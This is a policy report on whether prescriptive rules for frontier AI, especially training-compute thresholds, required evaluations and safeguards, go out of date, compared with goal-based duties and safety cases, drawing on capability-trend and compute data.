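# Why fixed technical requirements for frontier AI would go out of date quickly

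## What is a fixed technical requirement, and what is the alternative?

Frontier AI refers to general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing systems. A small number of companies build them, and governments have begun to write laws specifically for those companies. Lawmakers can write a fixed technical requirement, also called a prescriptive rule, which specifies the means of safety, such as a number, a test or a piece of protective software. The alternative is a goal-based duty, which specifies only the outcome and lets the company choose the means.

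Critics of prescriptive rules say that the methods such rules require for AI fall behind the technology within months or a few years. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, even call the regulatory equivalent of a fixed roadside barrier unrealistic for AI. How far the criticism holds depends on the requirement, since "technical requirement" covers several quite different things.

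### The technical terms

"Frontier" has two meanings in policy writing. *Regulating the AI Frontier* (Toner and Fist, 2023), a summary of workshops with academics, companies and civil society, distinguishes models at or beyond the current cutting edge from models above some level of riskiness. The first group changes as better models appear, while the second would slowly fill up with old systems, because a risky model stays risky. Toner and Fist thought the first definition more workable for regulation, and this report uses it.

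Developers train a model by running a program that processes enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until its outputs improve. Engineers count the computation this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are elementary calculations such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do, especially whether it could help cause serious harm. It might consist of questions about virology or a practice computer network for the model to break into. A safeguard is a technical or organisational measure that reduces the chance of harm, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its users for misuse, or guarding the weights against theft.

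### Thresholds, required evaluations and required safeguards

Prescriptive rules for frontier AI come in three kinds, and the difference matters because each can go out of date without the others.

One kind is a threshold that decides who is regulated. The usual choice is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties begin. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to pick out general-purpose models with "systemic risk"; President Biden's executive order of 2023, since revoked, used 10^26, ten times as much. Nothing about a model becomes safer when its training run passes such a number. Its developer acquires duties, and whatever safety follows comes from those. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, describe compute thresholds as an initial filter: developers above the line must carry out extensive risk assessments, and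 the results determine whether further requirements apply. (A legislature could in principle forbid all training above a certain amount, and then the number would itself be the safety measure. The two thresholds just mentioned do not work that way.)

Lawmakers use compute as a measurable proxy for risk. Schuett and colleagues point out that this involves two substitutions, since compute stands in for capability and capability stands in for risk. Either substitution can introduce errors, so a threshold may be over-inclusive, catching harmless models, or under-inclusive, missing harmful ones.

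Rules use training compute, despite its roughness as a measure, mostly because of timing. A company needs to know whether a duty applies before it has to comply, and some duties begin before or during training, when nobody can yet test the finished model. Capabilities can also emerge unexpectedly, whereas a developer can plan its use of compute. Toner and Fist add that, for a given type of model, training compute correlates strongly with capability and is fairly easy to define, measure and verify. They also warn that companies could arrange their affairs to fall outside a rule while continuing the activity it was meant to cover, which this report calls regulatory arbitrage. They compare this to the American requirement to report financial transactions above $10,000, which led many people to break large payments into smaller ones.

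The next kind of prescriptive rule requires a specific evaluation. Schuett and colleagues imagine a law that requires developers to test for dangerous capabilities using a set protocol. If developers only have to run the test, a company can get an alarming result, file it correctly and still comply. If they have to pass it, the pass mark replaces a judgement about safety, and the rule's effectiveness depends on how well the test measures the danger.

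Finally, a rule can require a particular safeguard. Schuett and colleagues give the example of a requirement to fine-tune models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people compare a model's answers and further training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. The American handbook on laboratory biosafety shows how detailed such rules become in an older field. It assigns biological agents to levels and lists containment measures for each level, down to where the handwashing sinks should go. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, based its "AI Safety Levels" on the handbook's levels.

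A prescriptive rule is a bright-line rule when an official can establish a breach with almost no judgement, as with a numerical limit or a flat prohibition. Many prescriptive rules require more judgement. For example, "Evaluate the model for dangerous capabilities before release" specifies what the developer must do, but not which capabilities count as dangerous or how thorough the evaluation must be.

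### Goal-based duties and the labels around them

The alternative has no settled name. Writers call it principle-based, performance-based, outcome-based, goal-based or management-based regulation. Schuett and colleagues, who prefer "principle-based", observe that some scholars treat all these terms as near-synonyms. Decker's study for the British government, *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation* (2018), distinguishes them more carefully. The distinctions are worth keeping because an inspector would look at different things under each kind of regulation.

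A principle-based requirement states a broad, sometimes moral, standard of conduct. British financial firms, for instance, must show that treating customers fairly is central to their business model. A performance-based requirement specifies a measurable result. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003) contrasts this approach, in which the regulator writes the desired level of performance into the rule, with prescribing exactly what actions a company must take. A limit on factory chimney emissions is performance-based, since the owner may meet it with a filter, a cleaner fuel or a shorter working day.

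Requiring a result can be little different from requiring a particular means of achieving it. The Mercatus Center, an American research centre, cites a court's remark from 1988 that requiring a driver to be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring headlights. This is true as long as headlights are the only good way to see in the dark. If someone invented another, drivers could use it to meet the first requirement but would still need headlights to meet the second.

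Unlike the other types, management-based regulation requires companies to analyse their own hazards and write their own internal rules. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish three stages of a company's activity at which a regulator can step in: planning, acting and output. Management-based regulation applies to the planning stage, prescribed technology to the acting stage, and performance standards to the output stage. Decker separates management-based regulation from goal-based regulation because it concerns process rather than achieving the goal. Strictly speaking, a required planning process is itself a prescribed means, though it leaves companies a great deal of freedom.

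The food industry shows how this works in practice. American meat inspectors used to examine carcasses by sight and smell, a method known as "poke and sniff", which is little use against microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry processors to plan against contamination themselves. As Coglianese and Lazer describe the system, a company must:

- identify the hazards at every stage of processing;
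- find the points at which it can control them, and set a limit for each;
- decide how and how often to check those limits, and what to do when one fails;
- keep records of all of this.

The department does not approve the plans in advance. Its inspectors may review the plan and the records and take their own samples, and they can find a company in violation if its plan is inadequate or it shipped contaminated food. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that the method suits industries in which companies differ a lot and outputs are hard to monitor. Coglianese and Crum recommend it for AI and report that some early AI rules already contain elements of it.

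A plain goal raises a different difficulty, because it can be hard to show that the goal has been met. If the goal is to prevent a disaster that has not happened, there is nothing to measure directly. In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, the usual solution is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context of use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four components: the objectives, the argument that the developer has met them, the evidence for the argument, and the scope within which it holds. The reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to show otherwise.

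Buhl and colleagues say that the claim in a safety case must concern an outcome. A statement about a process, such as "We tested the system with the best available techniques", or about a product, such as "the design follows the standard", is not a safety case without an explanation of why it makes the system safe enough. This focus on outcomes is why the format suits goal-based duties. Safety cases spread through the energy, petrochemical and transport industries after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics complained that fixed design rules did not lead developers to assess the safety of their systems as a whole.

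### The speed limit and the reasonable speed

Schuett and colleagues, building on Decker, use motorway driving to illustrate the contrast. Lawmakers who want safe roads can set a limit of 70 miles per hour or require everyone to drive at a reasonable speed.

With the limit, the people who draft the rule decide once, in advance, how fast drivers may go. Drivers know what is allowed, and a police officer or a camera can check their speed against a number. As Decker notes, the question of whether 70 was safe in that afternoon's fog never comes up. With the duty to drive reasonably, drivers have to decide on every journey what speed is reasonable. The officer then has to judge whether that speed suited the traffic and the weather, and may disagree with the driver.

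For frontier AI, the timing matters most. Drafters set the content of a prescriptive rule when they write it, so the rule can reflect only what they knew then.

Pure forms of either approach are rare, and Decker finds hybrids nearly everywhere. Schuett and colleagues place individual requirements, rather than whole laws, on a spectrum from abstract principle to specific rule, because one statute may sensibly be specific about reporting and general about safeguards. A requirement may also become more specific over the years as good practice emerges, or less specific, as American nuclear regulation did from the 1990s after detailed requirements had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident.

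The same demand can also be more or less specific at different levels of law. Schuett and colleagues distinguish legislation, regulations issued by an agency, and voluntary standards written by standard-setting bodies, each more detailed than the last. A statute might require developers to manage serious risks, a regulation might add that they must examine biological risks, and a standard might name a test. In the EU, a company that follows a standard from an officially appointed body is presumed to comply with the law above it. This is a form of safe harbour, a provision under which following a stated method counts, or is presumed to count, as compliance with a broader duty. The company may use another method, but then it has to show that it complies.

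### One aim in four wordings

The table lists four requirements with the same aim, which is that the model must not materially help a novice make a biological weapon. The wordings and figures are invented for illustration.

| Form | How the requirement could read | What an inspector would check |
|---|---|---|
| Bright-line rule | No developer may release a model that scores above 40 per cent on Test V, run according to Annex B. | The score, and whether the developer followed Annex B |
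| Performance standard | In a controlled trial, the share of novices who complete the listed laboratory tasks must not be more than 5 percentage points higher with the model than without it. | The design of the trial and its result |
| Management duty | The developer must identify the ways in which the model could help a novice make such a weapon, set a control and a limit for each, monitor them, correct failures and keep records. | Whether the plan is adequate and whether staff follow it |
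| Bare goal | The model must not materially help a novice make a biological weapon. | Whether the developer's safety case is convincing |

The bright-line rule gives the inspector the least work. A score of 41 is a breach and a score of 39 is not, so nobody at the inspection needs to know any biology. The inspector also doesn't have to judge whether Test V has much to do with making weapons, because the drafters decided that when they chose the test.

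The performance standard comes closer to the aim, and it lets the developer choose how to reach the result, such as by removing dangerous material from the training data or training the model to refuse. But it still fixes the measure, and that measure is a proxy because the trial has to use harmless stand-ins for the real tasks. The result can also be hard to interpret. Suppose each group has 100 people, and 12 finish the tasks without the model and 15 with it. The difference is 3 points, under the limit of 5. But the usual 95 per cent margin of error for groups of that size is more than 9 points either way, so the true effect could lie anywhere from about minus 6 to plus 12. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take more than 2,000 people in each group. The drafters therefore have to say whether the limit applies to the measured difference or to the top of the range, because many models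 could pass under one rule and fail under the other.

Under the management duty, the inspector reads the developer's plans and records, much as a meat plant inspector does, and checks whether the developer has overlooked a hazard or ignored its own limits. A developer could fully satisfy this duty and still release a model that helps a novice, if an honest and thorough analysis missed something.

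The bare goal leaves open what "materially" means, who counts as a novice, and whether the comparison is with a search engine or with no help at all. The developer has to propose answers in its safety case and has an interest in choosing convenient ones, so the inspector needs enough expertise to reject them.

The four wordings also respond differently to changes in the system. Suppose that after release the developer gives the model a search tool and lets it spend more computation on each answer. The weights are unchanged, but the system can do more. Improvements like these, which do not come from a better base model, are called non-model gains. If Annex B describes a test without tools, the score does not change and the developer still complies with the bright-line rule. Under the performance standard, the outcome depends on whether the novices in the trial had the search tool. Under the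 management duty, the inspector would ask whether the developer reopened its hazard analysis when it added the tool. Under the bare goal, the source of the improvement does not matter, and the developer is in breach as soon as the help becomes material, although somebody has to notice.

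## Why would fixed requirements fall behind, and what does the argument assume?

The developer who added a search tool in the last example went on complying with a test that no longer described its product. Critics of prescriptive rules expect this to happen to most fixed requirements for frontier AI, and soon. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A prescriptive rule contains what its drafters knew when they wrote it.
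2. The link between the prescribed means and safety changes, because developers keep changing how they build, train and use their models.
3. Lawmakers revise the rule more slowly than that link changes.
4. So for some part of its life the rule lets dangerous models through, burdens harmless ones, or does both.

The "link" is how much complying with the rule makes a model safer. For a threshold, it is how well the number identifies the models that need attention.

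*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a case in which the link between training computation and capability changed quickly. In 2024 many people expected the next frontier model to be much larger than its predecessors and trained with far more computation. In September OpenAI instead released o1, which it had trained to work through a question before answering. The same model does better on many tasks when it has more time to think, so its ability depends partly on how much computation it uses after training. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Nearly all the other frontier companies soon copied the approach. As a result, any existing rule that used training computation to estimate capability became less accurate.

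### Where the argument comes from

The complaint that technology speeds up while the procedures of government do not is older than frontier AI. Legal scholars call it the pacing problem. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects essays about the problem, on technologies including nanotechnology, biotechnology and robotics. In the introduction, Andrew Askland observes that regulations often address a "snapshot" of a technology. He gives the example of privacy law, where drafters aim at the information technologies and practices of the day, and companies then move on to others that the wording doesn't cover. Askland offers this as something lawyers will recognise and doesn't measure how often it happens.

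In the same volume, *Principles-Based Regulation and Emerging Technology* (Marchant and Carter, 2011) discusses the approach that critics now recommend for AI. But Askland identifies a problem with that approach, arguing that officials can't apply a principle well if they misunderstand the facts to which they apply it. A regulator who doesn't understand how a model works will struggle to say whether it is safe enough, however flexible the wording of the law. Replacing a rule with a goal removes outdated content from the statute, but the officials who enforce it can still have outdated knowledge.

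AI developers make this argument themselves. In its July 2025 proposal, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, Anthropic opposed rigid government standards, arguing that evaluation methods go out of date within months. It suggested that the law should instead require the largest developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing serious risks, and forbid them to lie about whether they follow it. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this approach, since a company that writes its own framework has much control over its compliance costs. It also runs evaluations on every new model, so it is well placed to notice when an evaluation stops working. Neither fact establishes whether the claim is true, so it needs evidence from people who don't sell models.

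### When is a rule worth writing?

A rule doesn't have to last for ever to be worth having. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, supplies a way of thinking about how long is long enough. Somebody has to work out what good conduct is in a given situation, and the question is when. With a rule such as the speed limit, lawmakers do it once, in advance. With what Kaplow calls a "standard", companies and officials do it case by case, as with the reasonable speed. (His "standard" is a broad duty such as "take reasonable care", and has nothing to do with the technical standards that standard-setting bodies publish.)

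Rules therefore take more work to write than broad duties, but less to apply. Writing a detailed rule makes sense when a law covers a million nearly identical situations, as parking law does, because lawmakers can do the thinking once for all of them. It is probably a waste of their time when the law covers only two. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to act on the law if they can easily find out what it requires. A clear rule can thus change behaviour more than a duty whose content emerges only after people act.

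Technological change adds a deadline, because the rule has to recover its extra drafting cost before it expires. The break-even life is

extra cost of writing ÷ (saving per application × applications per year).

Suppose, using invented figures, that a detailed testing rule costs $10 million more to write than a broad duty, mostly for research and consultation. Each time the rule applies, the developer and the regulator together save $0.5 million that they would otherwise spend arguing about what the duty requires. If five developers each release three models a year, the rule applies 15 times and saves $7.5 million a year, so it breaks even after 10 ÷ 7.5 = 1.33 years, or 16 months. The more often the rule applies, the sooner it breaks even. With 5 applications a year it would have to last four years to recover its extra cost, and with 150 it would do so in under two months.

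This weakens the case for rules about frontier AI, because few companies build the systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that there are five to ten in the United States. A car safety rule applies to every model from every manufacturer and may stay sensible for decades. A frontier AI rule would spread its cost over few applications and might also go out of date quickly.

The calculation leaves out the cost of wrong decisions, which could easily be larger than everything it includes. SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that the governor vetoed in 2024, counted damage of more than $500 million among its "critical harms". If an outdated test raised the chance of letting through a harm of that size by one in a thousand at each application, the expected loss would be $0.5 million each time. That would cancel the saving, and the rule would never pay for itself however long it lasted.

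Regulators applying a broad duty could just as well be more likely, again by one in a thousand, to let a persuasive developer talk them into approving a dangerous model. In that case the rule is worth $1 million per application and breaks even in 8 months. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either probability. So the economic model shows that it matters how often a rule is used and how long it lasts, but it isn't enough to choose between a rule and a duty for frontier AI.

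The argument also assumes that everyone knows what compliance costs. In practice, a developer knows this much better than the regulator does. Under a broad duty to do what is reasonable, the developer can exaggerate the cost of a safeguard to avoid adopting it, but this doesn't work when a rule simply requires the safeguard.

A regulator could try to reduce errors by writing a more detailed rule, for instance one that specifies which tools the model has during a test and how much computation it may use on each answer. Kaplow separates this choice, between simple and complex laws, from the choice of when to decide their content. A crude rule will cover too many cases or too few even in a field that never changes, and more detail can help with that. But in a field that changes quickly, each added detail can also go out of date.

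### How much changes before a rule takes effect?

The 16 months in the example start when the rule takes effect, but the knowledge in the rule dates from when it was drafted. Suppose 32 months pass between drafting and taking effect. That is about the time from the political agreement on the EU's AI Act in December 2023 to August 2026, when the Act's fines for developers of general-purpose models were due to start.

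The length of the tasks that AI systems can complete is one measure of how much can change in 32 months. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a "time horizon" for each model, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the horizon had doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025, but every 89 days since 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gives a doubling time between those two figures, 4.2 months, for METR's stricter horizon, at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time.

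The choice among these figures makes a large difference. The table starts with a model that can do one-hour tasks when the drafters finish.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 32 months | Horizon when enforcement begins |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 4.6 | About 24 hours, or three working days |
| 4 months | 8 | 256 hours, or more than six working weeks |
| 89 days | 10.9 | Nearly 2,000 hours, or about a working year |

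These extrapolations call for caution. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, but that is only about a third of a doubling, or some five weeks at the four-month pace. The bigger difficulty is that METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and all three horizons in the table are longer than that. In the spring of 2026 it could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of one hour, so the horizon doubled at least four times in a little over a year. The tasks also come largely from software work, and a model that can program for a week without help is not necessarily any better at helping somebody make a pathogen.

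Subject to those cautions, a rule that takes 32 months to reach enforcement and another 16 to recover its cost must still make sense 48 months after drafting. That is 12 doublings at the four-month pace and nearly 7 at the seven-month pace. If the rule's usefulness depends on what models can do, few drafters would expect it to stay useful that long.

### Does faster progress make a rule obsolete?

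Growth in capability, however fast, makes a rule obsolete only when it changes how well the required measures keep systems safe. Rapid change in the technology therefore doesn't by itself mean that any rule about it will soon be useless.

Britain's 70-mile-an-hour limit dates from 1965. Cars have become far more powerful since, and the limit still does its job, because the damage in a crash depends on how fast the car was going and not on how fast it could have gone. (Better brakes may have made the limit stricter than it needs to be. If so, it has aged by becoming over-inclusive, which is a milder problem than failing to prevent crashes.)

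Several fixed requirements for AI developers are like this:

- Report a serious incident to the regulator within a set number of days.
- Keep records of training runs and safety tests for a set number of years.
- Do not make false statements about whether the company follows its own safety policy.
- Do not punish an employee who reports a danger.
- Notify the regulator before releasing a new frontier model.

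None of these reporting duties depends on a particular architecture or training method. A regulator who hears about an incident within three days knows more than one who never hears of it, whether the model can work alone for an hour or for a month. If anything, such duties become more valuable as models become more capable, since there is more to find out. Schuett and colleagues favour broad principles for most purposes, but they think lawmakers can already specify the categories of information that developers must report. A category may become less informative, as training computation did after o1, but this does little damage as long as developers still report the others.

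These rules mostly produce information and accountability, so a developer could obey all five and still release a dangerous model. The argument that requirements go out of date applies most strongly to those that specify how to make a model safe or how to judge whether it is safe, because both depend on the model's inner workings and on what it can do. Security rules fall in between. Requiring two people to approve any access to a model's weights should work against a careless or bribed employee for a long time, but a rule that names a particular firewall works only until attackers learn how to get past it, and they may soon have AI systems to help them.

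A change in the link may also mean only that lawmakers chose a poor trigger, not that they should stop using fixed ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan strongly criticize thresholds based on a model's properties, and they doubt that an agency could keep such thresholds up to date even if it had the power to. Yet one alternative they suggest is another number, a developer's total annual spending on AI research and development. They expect this kind of trigger to work better as training methods change, because a company at the frontier will presumably spend heavily whichever method it uses. Even if they are wrong about spending, some proxies stay useful longer than others.

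The claim that a rule contains only what its drafters knew also has exceptions. A law can refer to whatever list or test an agency currently publishes, so its requirements can be updated without amending the law. The agency then has to keep the requirements current, and the argument depends on whether it can revise them faster than developers change their methods.

### Why the argument needs more than obsolescence

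Even if all the premises hold for some rule, they show only that the rule will go wrong, not that a goal-based duty would do better. An outdated test that catches half the dangerous models may be preferable to a duty that nobody is competent to enforce. An argument for replacing the rule with a broad duty therefore also needs premises about the companies and the regulators.

Schuett and colleagues do so explicitly. They recommend that lawmakers begin with high-level principles, have regulators and third parties supervise developers closely, and quickly build up the regulators' abilities. They list seven assumptions behind this advice:

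- **A.** The risks from frontier AI are poorly understood and change quickly.
- **B.** Many safety practices are immature. Companies rely on evaluations for dangerous capabilities, for example, but have no established best practice for running them.
- **C.** Frontier developers are best placed to invent better practices. They employ many of the leading safety researchers and can give them unrestricted access to models.
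- **D.** Developers' incentives differ from the public interest, and competition will probably lead them to invest too little in safety.
- **E.** Regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information.
- **F.** Regulators are better at assessing whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules.
- **G.** Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty, because they are few and rich.

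Only the first two concern the state of the technology, and they mix two problems. One is that the right safeguard may change after lawmakers have written the rule, which is the pacing problem. The other is that nobody may know the right safeguard when the rule is written. A rule written without that knowledge is wrong from the start, so it doesn't go out of date. Faster revision helps when the right safeguard changes, but finding the right safeguard takes research. Without that research, an agency that can amend its rules every month will produce a series of bad guesses.

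The assumption about incentives is strange in a case for principles, and Schuett and colleagues admit that it could support either principles or detailed rules. If companies can't be trusted, it seems unwise to let them interpret their own duties. But untrustworthy companies will also look for loopholes in a detailed rule and do the minimum it requires. They conclude that developers need close supervision, which makes the regulator's abilities central to the proposal.

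The argument depends heavily on the claim that regulators can judge safety practices more easily than they can prescribe them. Schuett and colleagues say that judging is significantly easier, that regulators have or will soon have some of the expertise, and that they can ask independent specialists for help where they don't. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, and a person who could never have designed a bridge may be able to spot an error in the calculations. But a bridge inspector has accepted methods of calculation to check against, and frontier AI mostly lacks them if its safety practices are as immature as the argument assumes. The developer also knows the model better than the regulator does and wants a favorable verdict. A regulator that knows too little to write a good rule may well know too little to see what is missing from a safety case that looks good. The claim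 is plausible for a well-staffed agency with access to the models, but doubtful for a small one that sees only what companies send it.

Schuett and colleagues concede that if any of the seven assumptions is doubtful, a more rule-heavy approach might be better. Lawmakers could then specify permitted training procedures, list capabilities that models must not have, or cap the computation used in training. Three conditions would favour this approach: adequate safety measures exist and lawmakers can put them into words, people outside the frontier companies can innovate on safety about as well as those inside, and legal certainty is a major aim. In 2024 they thought these conditions did not yet hold overall, though some measures were ready to be written into specific rules.

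In-house experts at American nuclear regulators wrote detailed rules from the start. Schuett and colleagues point out that these regulators initially knew more about reactors than the industry did, because the American military had developed the technology. With frontier AI, companies have most of the knowledge, so nuclear regulation may not be a good precedent for starting with detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues expect this imbalance to shrink as regulators gain experience and good practices become established, and they recommend making the law more specific as that happens.

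## How well do training-compute thresholds keep up with AI development?

The sole purpose of a compute threshold is to identify the few models that deserve close attention without burdening other developers. Legislators chose training compute because developers can estimate it before training ends, it is expensive, and it has tracked capability fairly well.

Universities and small companies can't afford a training run above the threshold, so the law doesn't need to list exemptions for them. Anthropic's chief executive has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public records of AI models, estimates that the run took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

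Epoch trusts the link between training compute and capability enough to estimate one from the other. When a company doesn't disclose how much compute it used to train a model, Epoch often infers the amount from the model's scores on standard tests. When Epoch tried this on models whose training compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size matters much more for a model near the threshold than for one fifty times above it.

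### Estimating the computation

For an ordinary language model, a short formula gives a good approximation:

C = 6ND

Here C is the training computation in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training data. For each token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 operations. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about 4 more operations per parameter.

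Two of Meta's Llama 3 models serve as examples:

- 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens: 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The smaller model falls below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the larger one used almost four times the threshold. A developer normally chooses the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) before a run begins, so it can tell a regulator in advance whether a model will exceed the threshold.

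Some newer designs make N ambiguous. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active for each token, so the formula gives a result 23 times higher with the total than with the active count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) mentions such designs as a reason to ask which computation should count. If a law counts the operations a developer performs, N should be the number of active parameters, since the others are not used for that token.

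### The thresholds in law

| Law | Threshold | What follows for a model above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes "systemic risk", and the developer must assess and reduce it | In force |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency duties, with heavier ones for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| South Korea, decree under the AI Basic Act | 10^26 | Risk assessment and safety management | In force since January 2026 |
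| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Safety and reporting duties for large developers | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |

California counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and the EU counts cumulative training computation.

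The EU's compute threshold creates only a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold for its capabilities. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that California's law doesn't allow regulators to use capability instead of compute.

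### More models cross the line every year

When EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, GPT-4 was one of very few models above it. Epoch has since identified 33, in a list that ends in mid-2025, and names another 22 that it believes are below the threshold but can't rule out. Epoch calls only nine of the 33 estimates high-precision and describes ten as speculative, mostly because developers publish so little. A regulator that can require developers to disclose their training compute would have more accurate figures.

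Frontier training runs now far exceed the EU's threshold. According to Epoch, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a threshold set at the frontier would fall behind it by a factor of ten in 17 months. The largest run Epoch knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 50 times the EU's threshold and 5 times California's.

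Many models will pass the higher threshold too. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolates trends in investment, chip prices and the number of models released each year. It projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The figures are 10 and 61 if investment stalls, and 80 and 528 if it booms. The forecast counts only models that Epoch considers notable and treats all versions built on one base model as a single model, so a law that counted each version separately would cover more. Epoch concludes that regulators will have to cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

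Whether covering the extra models is a mistake depends on which of Toner and Fist's two meanings of "frontier" the law was meant to capture. If the law is aimed at the cutting edge, a fixed threshold covers too many models as the edge advances. Inflection-2 and Aramco's Metabrain are both on Epoch's list, for example, but neither is anywhere near the cutting edge in 2026. If the law is aimed at models above some level of danger, the longer list may simply mean that there are more dangerous models.

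### The same capability takes less and less computation

Developers also get more out of each operation over time by improving data, architectures and training recipes. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that needs 10^25 FLOP today would need about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP (10^25 ÷ 3^3) in three years. A model with that capability would then fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by a factor of 27.

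A threefold yearly fall in the computation needed is close to the middle of the best-known estimate. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) compared models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. After three years, a capability that once took 10^25 FLOP would need 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP at the slow end of that range and only 6.8 × 10^22 at the fast end. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier version of Ord's report, gives a fourfold yearly fall in the cost of training a model like GPT-4, but that figure includes cheaper chips, which make a run less expensive without reducing the number of operations in it.

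These estimates concern general performance. Nobody has measured how fast the computation needed to reach a specific dangerous capability is falling, and it could be falling faster or slower.

Epoch's check of its method for estimating training compute from test scores already shows some blurring around the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Test scores for Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter model suggested 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, about three times the true figure. Those for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B suggested 1.5 × 10^25, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. Both models fall below the threshold, but Epoch's curve associates their scores with models above it. The method's average error is a factor of 2.2, so either result could be chance, but in that case the threshold separates models that differ by less than anyone can reliably measure.

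Over time, a fixed threshold therefore covers more models that are no longer at the frontier and misses more models that are as capable as frontier models were when legislators set the threshold.

### What the training run leaves out

Efficiency gains happen during training, but developers can also improve a system in ways that add little to its training compute, or that change what that total indicates about its capabilities.

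Ord concentrates on computation during use, known as inference, which a company can increase instead of training a larger model. His example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times more computation than usual on a task and performs like a model trained with 10^27. The rule of thumb behind it is in the Forethought version, and counts in factors of ten:

effective training factors = training factors + 0.7 × inference factors

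The model was trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the smallest training run that would trigger the EU's presumption. Each tenfold increase in inference compute counts as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training compute, so a 10,000-fold increase in inference adds 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 to the exponent. The total is equivalent to 10^26.8 FLOP of training, well over every threshold in the table.

*The Inference Gap*, a 2026 paper from the ICML machine-learning conference, uses the term "threshold decoupling" for when a developer keeps a model's training compute below the threshold but uses heavy computation when running it, getting frontier-level abilities without the extra scrutiny. The closest real examples are OpenAI's small reasoning models, such as o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at coding. Epoch thinks o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably all trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

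Counting inference compute as well would be difficult, according to the Forethought essay. A training threshold applies to the model itself, whereas a threshold that included inference would depend on how each customer used the model. The same weights could fall outside the law for one question and within it for a harder one.

Reinforcement learning also makes training computation a less reliable measure of capability. Developers use this method to teach models to reason, by having them attempt many problems and rewarding the attempts that succeed. The law generally counts this computation toward the threshold, but a unit of it doesn't add the same amount of capability as a unit of ordinary training. Ord cites a report that xAI used about as much computation on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on the initial training, some 10^26 FLOP, and judges that performance did not improve much as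 a result. By contrast, on certain science and mathematics tests, early reasoning models matched ordinary models of similar size trained with ten times the computation. Two models trained with the same total computation can therefore differ greatly in ability, depending on how their developers divided it between initial training and reinforcement learning.

Distillation also breaks the link between training compute and ability. A developer trains a small model to imitate the answers of a larger one, or of the same model after longer reasoning, and the small model acquires much of the ability with less compute. The clearest demonstration is DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, which repeatedly searched through possible moves to find better ones, then trained itself to choose those moves without searching. After 40 days its rating with search was 5,185, against 3,739 for the version that had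 beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Without search it still reached 3,055, the level of a professional player. Ord thinks the same process could work for language models, but by October 2025 he had seen no laboratory succeed with it, which he took as a reason for doubt.

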